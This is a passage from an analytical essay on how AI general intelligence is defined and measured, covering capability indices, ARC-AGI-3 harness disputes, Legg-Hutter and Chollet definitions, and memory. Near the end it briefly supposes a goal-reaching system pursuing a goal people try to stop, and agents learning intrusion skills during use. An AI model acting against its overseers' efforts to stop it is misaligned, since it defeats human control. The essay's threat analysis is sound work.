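Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scored 126 and Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, scored 162. Since the first models that reason step by step came out in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year.

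AI models' skills in different domains largely go together, as they must for one number to predict many scores. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 when both benchmarks tested the same kind of skill, such as coding, and 0.68 when they tested different kinds. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

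But the index doesn't fit all benchmarks equally well. It correlates at 0.90 with the typical benchmark that goes into it and at 0.46 with the one it fits worst. The distances on the scale also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in smartness as going from 85 to 100. So a steady 14 points a year doesn't mean models get smarter by the same amount every year.

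People are even harder to place on the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating is right for both, and it tries four axes instead of one. Epoch AI itself called the method behind its single-axis index "just an early attempt" in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

### Do the correlations only reflect scale?

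The main objection to these results is that the correlations may come from how language models are trained. Developers train them on much the same internet text, and usually use far more computing power for newer models. If a table mixes GPT-2 from 2019 with models from 2025, the new ones will score higher on almost every test, so the scores will correlate even if the skills are unrelated. Epoch AI concedes that this inflates its own correlations.

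Krakauer's study contains a partial reply. He took 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the first factor captured 90% of the variance. He then removed the trend over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first factor still captured 77% of the variance. Models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

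Krakauer also compared models that came out close together. The factor explained 92% of the variance among seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks it fell because labs began to specialize, but with only seven models in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill off against another. When he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally, they will correlate at −0.25 on average, regardless of how the models' skills are related. The average therefore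 doesn't show a trade-off, although the pattern among the individual tests may be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated.

Size can still affect scores after the effect of time is removed. Two laboratories can release models in the same month with very different budgets, and the larger model may be better at everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor in earlier studies often just reflects size. In his alternative statistical model, size affects capabilities, and capabilities plus some measurement error determine scores. The dominant factor then disappears, and the statistical model fits the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis does.

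Ilić and Gignac's data suggest that a model's size only partly explains its score on the general factor. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, correlated at 0.54 with that score, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, since a small model can train on a great deal of text.

Even if scale explains the whole factor, one score can still predict another. If you don't know children's ages, their shoe sizes help predict how well they read, because both increase with age, but giving a child larger shoes won't improve their reading. Likewise, a high mathematics score can suggest that a language model is large and broadly trained, and therefore probably good at law too. The prediction fails if the developer raised the mathematics score in some other way, such as by training the model on mathematics alone.

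### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligent beings can be ranked on one scale, which they call the linear model. In the model's usual form, AI progresses from narrow systems below human level to human-level general intelligence, and then to superintelligence. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially often depend on the linear model, because intelligence can't follow an exponential curve unless it can be measured on a single scale.

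They object that "human level" is a moving target and favours whatever humans happen to be good at. Their deeper objection is that any single scale is arbitrary, because someone has to divide thinking into kinds of task, decide how much each kind matters and combine the scores. One reasonable choice of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and another would give a very different score. They see no reason to think that seeing objects in a cluttered room and solving word puzzles are parts of one quantity.

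In their view, general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. It varies in degree along a huge number of dimensions, and there is no correct way to add them up.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems with jagged abilities, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, "savant" systems. To match a normal person, such systems would have to get worse at some things as well as better at others. So AI may never pass through a humanlike stage, and Schneider warns that people who expect one before superintelligence could be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of the savant because of the stereotypes attached to it.

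Their own term is "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans. The more an intelligence resembles ours, the more familiar it is, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either. A strange intelligence can be brilliant at a task and still make mistakes at it that almost no one would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is software that labels images. Researchers can make it give a picture a completely wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs don't understand what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans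 lack general intelligence.

They conclude that a bizarre failure at one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that excellent performance at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad abilities. The first point is a warning to people who dismiss a chatbot because it can't count ducks, and the second contradicts premise 2.

The factor analyses found a moderate average correlation between skills in people, 0.45 to 0.50, and higher correlations in language models. These findings count against part of the case made by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different skills correlate weakly, and who cite poor correlations among human skills. A single number loses much less when it is used only to rank language models on text-based tests.

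A single measure of general ability loses much more information when it is used to compare AI with people than when it is used to compare models with each other. Correlations between tests depend on how the models score relative to each other, not on how well they do by human standards. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a law exam, and 1, 2 and 3 out of 100 on a counting test that any child could pass. The two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the differences between the models, yet all three are savant systems. Language models can therefore have a strong general factor and still be as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think.

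This limits how much the general factor supports premise 2. A language model that beats other models at mathematics will probably beat them at law too, but it doesn't follow that a model that beats people at mathematics will beat people at law.

### How much one success should change the estimate

A success can be evidence of general intelligence without proving it, and Bayes's rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is general, and the system then succeeds at an impressive task. For simplicity, treat "general" as a yes-or-no matter. If G means that the system is general and S means that it succeeds, then

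P(G | S) = P(S | G) P(G) / [P(S | G) P(G) + P(S | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems are general, and that general systems succeed at a task 90% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. Then 90 general systems and 540 others would succeed. Since only 90 of the 630 successes come from general systems, seeing a system succeed raises the chance that it is general from 10% to about 14%.

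If only 10% of the other systems can do the task, then 90 general systems and 90 others succeed, and the chance that a successful system is general rises to 50%.

The same level of performance can be stronger or weaker evidence that a system is general, depending on how often systems can succeed at the task without being general. So a more superhuman performance may add nothing to the evidence. A calculator that multiplies a thousand times faster than the last one is still doing something that narrow machines do easily.

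The same reasoning applies to failures. Suppose a system with a 10% chance of being general makes a silly mistake that 80% of non-general systems would make. If only 1% of general systems would make it, the chance that this system is general falls to about 0.1%. But if general AI is strange, and perhaps half of general systems would make it, the chance falls only to about 6%. The first half of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends on general AI often making such mistakes.

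Several successes are stronger evidence than one if the tests differ enough. Ten independent successes of the weaker kind, 90% against 60%, would raise the chance from 10% to about 86%. If all ten tests measured the same thing, the chance would be only about 14%, the same as after one success. Benchmark scores correlate strongly, so a long table of them can be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the training method matters

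Estimating how often systems succeed at a task without being general requires knowing how they got their skill. Engineers build chess engines specifically to play chess. If these engines win as often as general systems would, a win leaves the estimated probability that a system is general at 10%.

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a harder case because the questions covered so many subjects. Ilić and Gignac recall that the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that Watson's makers had designed it for the show's questions and that it would probably do poorly on reasoning tasks. He proposed giving computers a new set of IQ tests at two levels. At the first, the makers could supply data and algorithms afterwards, and at the second, the computer would have to organize the information by itself. He thought only success at the second level would show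 real intelligence.

A language model, by contrast, learns in its basic training to predict the next word in an enormous and varied collection of text. As Kearns explains, people produced this text while arguing about politics, working out mathematics and recalling history, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at reproducing the results of many kinds of thinking. Its score on a law exam can rise even if nobody was trying to raise that score.

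Epoch AI draws a similar contrast between AlphaGo, which could only play Go, and language models, which were trained on largely unsorted web text and soon overtook specialized programs at many language tasks.

Two models in Epoch AI's data suggest how training mainly on one kind of material affects general capability. DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B came out on the same day in November 2023 and are almost the same size. DeepSeek trained its model mainly on computer code, while 01.AI trained Yi-34B on general text. DeepSeek Coder scores about 96 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Yi-34B scores about 117. Neither size nor release date can explain the gap, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

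Broad training makes success at one task better evidence of other skills. But a developer can also train a language model specifically for one skill, much as a chess engine is trained for chess. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability affects every score, so improving it raises them all. On the "contingent" explanation, the skills are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

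Both explanations predict roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI regards the Claude factor as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy investment in specialized training data as possibly stronger evidence. But that investment isn't conclusive, because training on one specialized task may also improve performance on others.

Which explanation is right matters for premise 2. A breakthrough in mathematics is a sign of progress in nearly everything else if the deep explanation is right, but it may only show that a developer worked hard on mathematics if the contingent one is. In that case, models could still become good at nearly everything, but developers would have to work on each improvement separately. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual task that models haven't met in training, to see whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders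 don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them.

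## What "smart" can mean: four definitions compared

Defining general intelligence as "succeeding at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones" is too loose to settle whether a particular system has it. Researchers who want more precision measure different things: how well a system reaches goals in many environments, how efficiently it learns new skills, how closely its abilities match those of an educated person, or how well it already performs across many tasks. A system can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. "Smart" in the argument from skill to danger could refer to any of them, and some are much more relevant to danger than others.

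### Reaching goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a formula for it. Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them, such as a game or a maze. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number measuring how well the agent is doing. The agent then chooses its next action.

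In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
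- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple by this standard, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length is almost certainly complex.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

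Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer that 10 comes next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be marked wrong.

The weights can determine which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two scores 0.5. A generalist that gets half the reward in all three scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. If the same total weight were spread equally, the specialist would score about 0.29 and the generalist would still score 0.4375.

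A specialist that is perfect only in the most complex of the three environments would score 0.125. Deep Blue is such a specialist, since chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low, lower than that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards so far. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

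*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Without that appeal, the definition doesn't specify how much each environment should count, and the example shows how much the result depends on those weights. Even if we accept Occam's razor, K depends a little on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for any reasonable language, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

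A bigger practical problem is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain specializes in processing human sensory information. So nobody can use their formula to determine whether an AI system is smarter than a person. The formula does show why superhuman skill at one complicated task adds almost nothing to intelligence in this sense.

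Yudkowsky and Soares give a less mathematical version of the same idea in their book. They divide intelligence into prediction (working out what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome). A driver on the way to the airport predicts that the traffic light ahead will turn red, and steers by choosing a route. Legg and Hutter's agent needs both abilities, because it has to work out how its environment behaves and choose actions that get it a reward.

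The division between prediction and steering is useful for thinking about language models, whose basic training consists entirely of prediction. The two skills also differ in how far they lead people to agree. Two excellent forecasters will usually agree about whether it's going to rain tomorrow, but skill at steering doesn't determine the destination, so excellent drivers can be on their way to different cities.

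### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the measure is roughly

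(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, with the more important tasks counting for more.

Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed doesn't count. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the final test differs from the practice. It is 0 if the simplest method that worked during practice also works on the test.

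Suppose two programs learn the same unfamiliar game. Both reach a skill of 0.8, both start with priors of 0.1, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.7, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this definition, the first program is twice as intelligent as the second, even though both end up equally good at the game.

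Suppose a third program plays the game perfectly because a programmer wrote the whole solution into it. Its priors are 1. In the version of generalization difficulty that Chollet uses here, anything the program already contains makes the task easier, so the difficulty is 0, which makes the score 0. By this standard, a calculator's skill at arithmetic reflects its designers' intelligence and none of its own, however fast it is.

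If a training procedure produces a network that plays one video game, Chollet likewise counts the procedure as the intelligent system and the network as only its output. He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks to include. They want one scale for every possible mind, but he thinks that a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a definite set of tasks, and that for now, researchers can meaningfully test only the tasks that matter to people.

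He doesn't claim that this is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. The doubt is reasonable, because an old judge may learn new things slowly and still make wiser decisions than a quick student, and most people would call the judge intelligent.

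### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests based on his definition. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 small video games, 110 of them secret. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how things behave, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so memorised facts are little help.

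To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. This makes it hard to score well by trying everything.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean every human can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

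The best AI models of March 2026 scored close to zero on the test: Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and a test version of Grok 4.20 0.1%. They could answer questions on more subjects than any scholar, but they could barely play games that people finished with no preparation. For a few months, this was probably the clearest evidence that superhuman recall is different from the ability to learn something new.

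However, part of the failure came from the test's harness, the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model can remember between moves. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

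GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI later ran it on the public games, but kept its private reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. Its score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The foundation had good reason to want a plain harness, because a more elaborate one can contain strategies that its human designers worked out, and the score then partly measures their skill. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

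But OpenAI's complaint was fair, even though the company has an obvious interest in higher scores. Unlike a harness full of strategies, its two changes give the model no information about the games, and a person playing the same game can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness. It scored 62.7% with the standard one, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down, and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes long conversations. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish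 the games.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels which harness produced each score. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The harness clearly matters, since Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none". But Sol scored only 38.3% on easier games in OpenAI's own experiment, where it had much the same advantages. Most of the difference must come from the model.

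Astra's score still isn't a complete measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes during the game, not the vast amount of text a model absorbed in training or any practice on similar puzzles. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 an earlier ARC test, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although its instructions hadn't explained the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It made the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to reduce this problem.

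Measuring efficiency in money also gives a different picture. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most real-world problems. Even so, the result shows that the best AI systems can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game rather than only repeat what they know.

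### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the well-known AI researcher Yann LeCun, also make learning the test of intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but they want to drop the word "general". They argue that humans seem general only because we can't see our own blind spots. Evolution made us good at the tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and recognizing objects. At chess, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is weak compared with a modern program, and writing one that beats him isn't very difficult.

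They propose a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks people can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns. They expect specialists to beat generalists. For example, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will be worse at folding proteins than one that concentrates on proteins.

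Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected LeCun's view in December 2025. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are "extremely general" because they could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He wasn't claiming that people have universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense is the ability to do well across all computable environments.

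Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind. People have limited time, memory and attention, so they can learn only a tiny share of all possible tasks. This is true, but it is a weak objection to Hassabis, who was talking about what brains could learn without those limits. It is also unclear why it should matter how large a share of all possible tasks people can learn. Most possible tasks are things like memorizing an endless random list, and being bad at them doesn't make anyone less able to run a company or direct a war.

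Their case for specialists has a similar weakness. It relies partly on a theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem applies when every possible problem counts equally, but the problems people care about share a lot of structure. If breadth always reduced skill, broadly trained language models wouldn't have overtaken specialized programs at many language tasks. AlphaFold is better evidence for their side, since a narrow system can still be the best tool for a narrow job, including some dangerous ones.

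### Matching a human profile

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with the thinking abilities of a well-educated adult, rather than asking about every possible environment or skill. Their ten-part test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing correlations between many kinds of mental test. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, so a system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100%.

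| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and change it, such as keeping track of a list while someone reorders it. Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. A system with this ability could apply a correction from last week without a reminder. Long-term memory retrieval is the ability to recall stored ideas quickly and to avoid inventing facts.

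Superhuman performance earns no extra points on this test. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, and a model that proved famous unsolved conjectures would get the same 10 points. The cap makes sense for a test of whether AI matches people, but the score can stay the same while a system becomes far more capable than any person in one field.

The total also doesn't show how a system's scores vary across abilities. A system with 5.7 points for every ability would score 57%, the same as GPT-5, but it could remember what it learned yesterday about as well as it did everything else. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. A system could even reach 90% without being able to form lasting memories.

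Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average allows strengths to make up for weaknesses. He argues that mental abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can hold back the rest. His alternative uses a family of averages. If the ten scores, as percentages, are s₁ to s₁₀, the average is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, where the formula doesn't work, he uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

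If a system has two abilities, scored 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50, and the mean at p = −1 is 40. Two scores of 62.5 would give 62.5 on all three measures, so the lower results come entirely from the imbalance.

Fourati's final score is the average of these results as p goes from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5 rather than the 57% in the table, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

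The new measure exposes the missing memory, but the exact figure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice about how to score a memory that doesn't work. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would have given about 39%.

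He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC test. This similarity is weak support for the measure because the scores are on different scales.

A zero in memory storage doesn't always ruin a person's other abilities. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ remained normal. Someone with full marks for nine abilities and a zero for memory storage would score 90% on the ordinary average and about 25% on the geometric mean, with Fourati's tiny number in place of the zero. A score of 25% seems too low for Molaison, who could hold a sensible conversation, but 90% seems too high because he couldn't have managed a job that lasted a month.

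How much the gap matters depends on what the system has to do and how well notes or other substitutes can fill it. The two scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are no longer the best AI systems.

### Broad performance now

The simplest definition considers only what a system can do today, regardless of how it learned or what its profile looks like. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI systems by comparing them with people. Their scheme classes a calculator as "no AI". An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the top 10% and the top 1%, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

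"Levels of AGI" applies its performance levels separately to narrow and general systems. This avoids confusing skill at some tasks with general ability, which is what makes the argument from superhuman skill to danger seem to work. The 2023 version rated AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging".

Goldfeder and colleagues object that any definition based on performance requires an endless list of tests, because there is always another task to try. They say speed of learning is easier to measure. But measuring learning is also difficult, since a model's result on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the choice of games, the harness and what the model practised beforehand.

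In February 2026, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, and that the evidence for this is clear. On a performance definition, the claim is easier to defend than it sounds, because people don't have to be good at everything to count as intelligent. A historian who can't solve equations or draw still counts, so it would be unfair to require a machine to match the best person in every field.

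Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that a statistical approximation of intelligent behaviour isn't general intelligence. Marcus had a definite alternative, having co-authored the test on which GPT-5 scored 57%. LeCun and his co-authors also reject the claim by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, arguing that skill with language isn't enough. They illustrate this with a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

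The two sides disagree about what intelligence is, as well as about what AI can do. If intelligence is what a system can do, a good enough approximation of intelligent behaviour is intelligence. Critics define it instead as whatever produces the behaviour. By that definition, a system might give all the right answers in the wrong way, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language. Researchers can test the critics' view, because it implies that a system that only approximates what people have written should fail when it meets something really new.

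The critics' claim that approximation breaks down on unfamiliar problems is much weaker than it was in February. A month after the *Nature* article, the best models scored under 1% on the secret games in ARC-AGI-3, which supported the claim. But by September, Astra had learned the same games with fewer actions than most successful testers. Critics can still point to kitchens and to the years of human text in the model's training.

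Performance can also fall while a system seems to get smarter. Zvi wrote in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, but it makes sense only if "intelligence" means something other than performance on useful work.

### The definitions applied

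The table applies the four definitions to five cases. The language model without lasting memory answers questions in a chat and forgets them afterwards. The agent is the same model running in software that lets it act, see the results and act again. The entries are rough judgements where no test result exists.

| | Reaching goals in many environments | Learning new skills efficiently | Matching a human profile | Broad performance now |
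|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Close to zero, since it is useless outside arithmetic | Zero, since it never learns | A few points for arithmetic and speed | "No AI" |
| Image generator | Very low, since it only makes pictures | Very low after training | At most 3 points out of 100, for visual generation | Strong but narrow |
| Language model without lasting memory | Fairly low when it only answers, because it can't try things and see what happens | Some learning within a conversation, which it then loses | 57% for GPT-5 | Broad but uneven, and the subject of the *Nature* dispute |
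| The same model run as an agent | Higher, because it can explore and correct mistakes | For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | About the same, unless its software makes up for missing memory | Broad, and able to finish longer tasks |
| Person | Unknown | An estimated 48% for the average tester on the public ARC-AGI-3 games | 100% for a well-educated adult, by definition | Competent at many tasks and expert at a few |

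The calculator fails on every definition, so premise 2 does not hold as a universal rule under any of them. The image generator does badly on three of the four, and on the fourth it counts only as a narrow system. The language model and the agent share the same trained network but differ on some of the definitions, because intelligence in those senses belongs to the whole system, including the software around the network. Someone who tests a model only in a chat window can therefore underestimate what it will do as an agent.

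The human profile has the least to do with danger. GPT-5 could gain four points by getting better at recognizing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm, judging music and speaking naturally, without becoming more dangerous. Planning, which matters a lot when a system acts on its own, is worth one point out of a hundred, and GPT-5 already has it. Superhuman skill at breaking into computers would add nothing to the score, because the test stops at the level of an educated adult. Individual abilities in the profile, such as lasting memory, indicate danger better than the total does.

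Broad performance bears directly on misuse, because a person who wants help with an attack cares what the system can do now. The dispute in *Nature* makes no difference to the victim, since a break-in at a hospital's computers does the same harm even if the system is only a statistical approximation of an expert hacker. But a general level such as "competent" or "expert" doesn't show whether the system is good at hacking, so anyone assessing the danger has to test that skill separately.

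Learning efficiency affects how long such tests stay useful. Deep Blue can only ever play chess, and its owners can know this without testing it on anything else. An agent that can work out an unfamiliar system by trying things may learn a skill during use that its developers never tested. Astra did this with small games that have fixed rules. A company's computer network is much messier, but an intruder also has to explore it, guess how it works and plan.

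Of the four definitions, the ability to reach goals in many environments is the most closely connected to loss of control. A system with this ability could also reach a goal that people are trying to stop it from reaching, if it had one, so a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure would be a reason to examine its goals very carefully. A system with a low score could still be dangerous. The calculator that could split the huge numbers behind RSA encryption would score close to zero because it would be useless in almost every other environment.

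## Long-term memory and learning after training

Someone could accept that a language model is smart but argue that it isn't dangerous, because it retains nothing between conversations and a system can't carry out a long plan without memory of it. Whether this argument holds depends on what the model actually loses when a conversation ends and what the software around it can store.

### What a model keeps and loses

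A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot's answer doesn't change the weights.

During a conversation, the model also has a context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the user's messages, the model's replies and any documents the user has added. The model can use a name mentioned an hour ago as long as it is still in the window. If the window fills up, the software has to drop or summarize some of the text. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty window, so anything else that carries over has to come from outside the model.

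*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing professional work, puts this into a formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e).

- θ is the model's weights, and θ′ is the weights after learning.
- s is whatever the surrounding software stores, such as notes and saved procedures, and s′ is the updated store.
- e is the new experience, for example a failed attempt and the error message that followed.
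- U is the method that turns experience into changes.

Lasting learning can therefore change the weights, the store or both. In all 17 systems the benchmark covered, including versions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the weights stayed frozen and only the store changed.

### Facts, events and skills

Psychologists distinguish memory for facts (Paris is the capital of France), for events (a trip to Paris last spring) and for skills (riding a bicycle). Henry Molaison's amnesia showed that brain damage can impair one kind and spare another. To treat his epilepsy, a surgeon had removed much of his hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new memories. He still knew many facts from before the operation. The psychologist Brenda Milner later had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better at it over three days, although he did not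 remember the earlier sessions.

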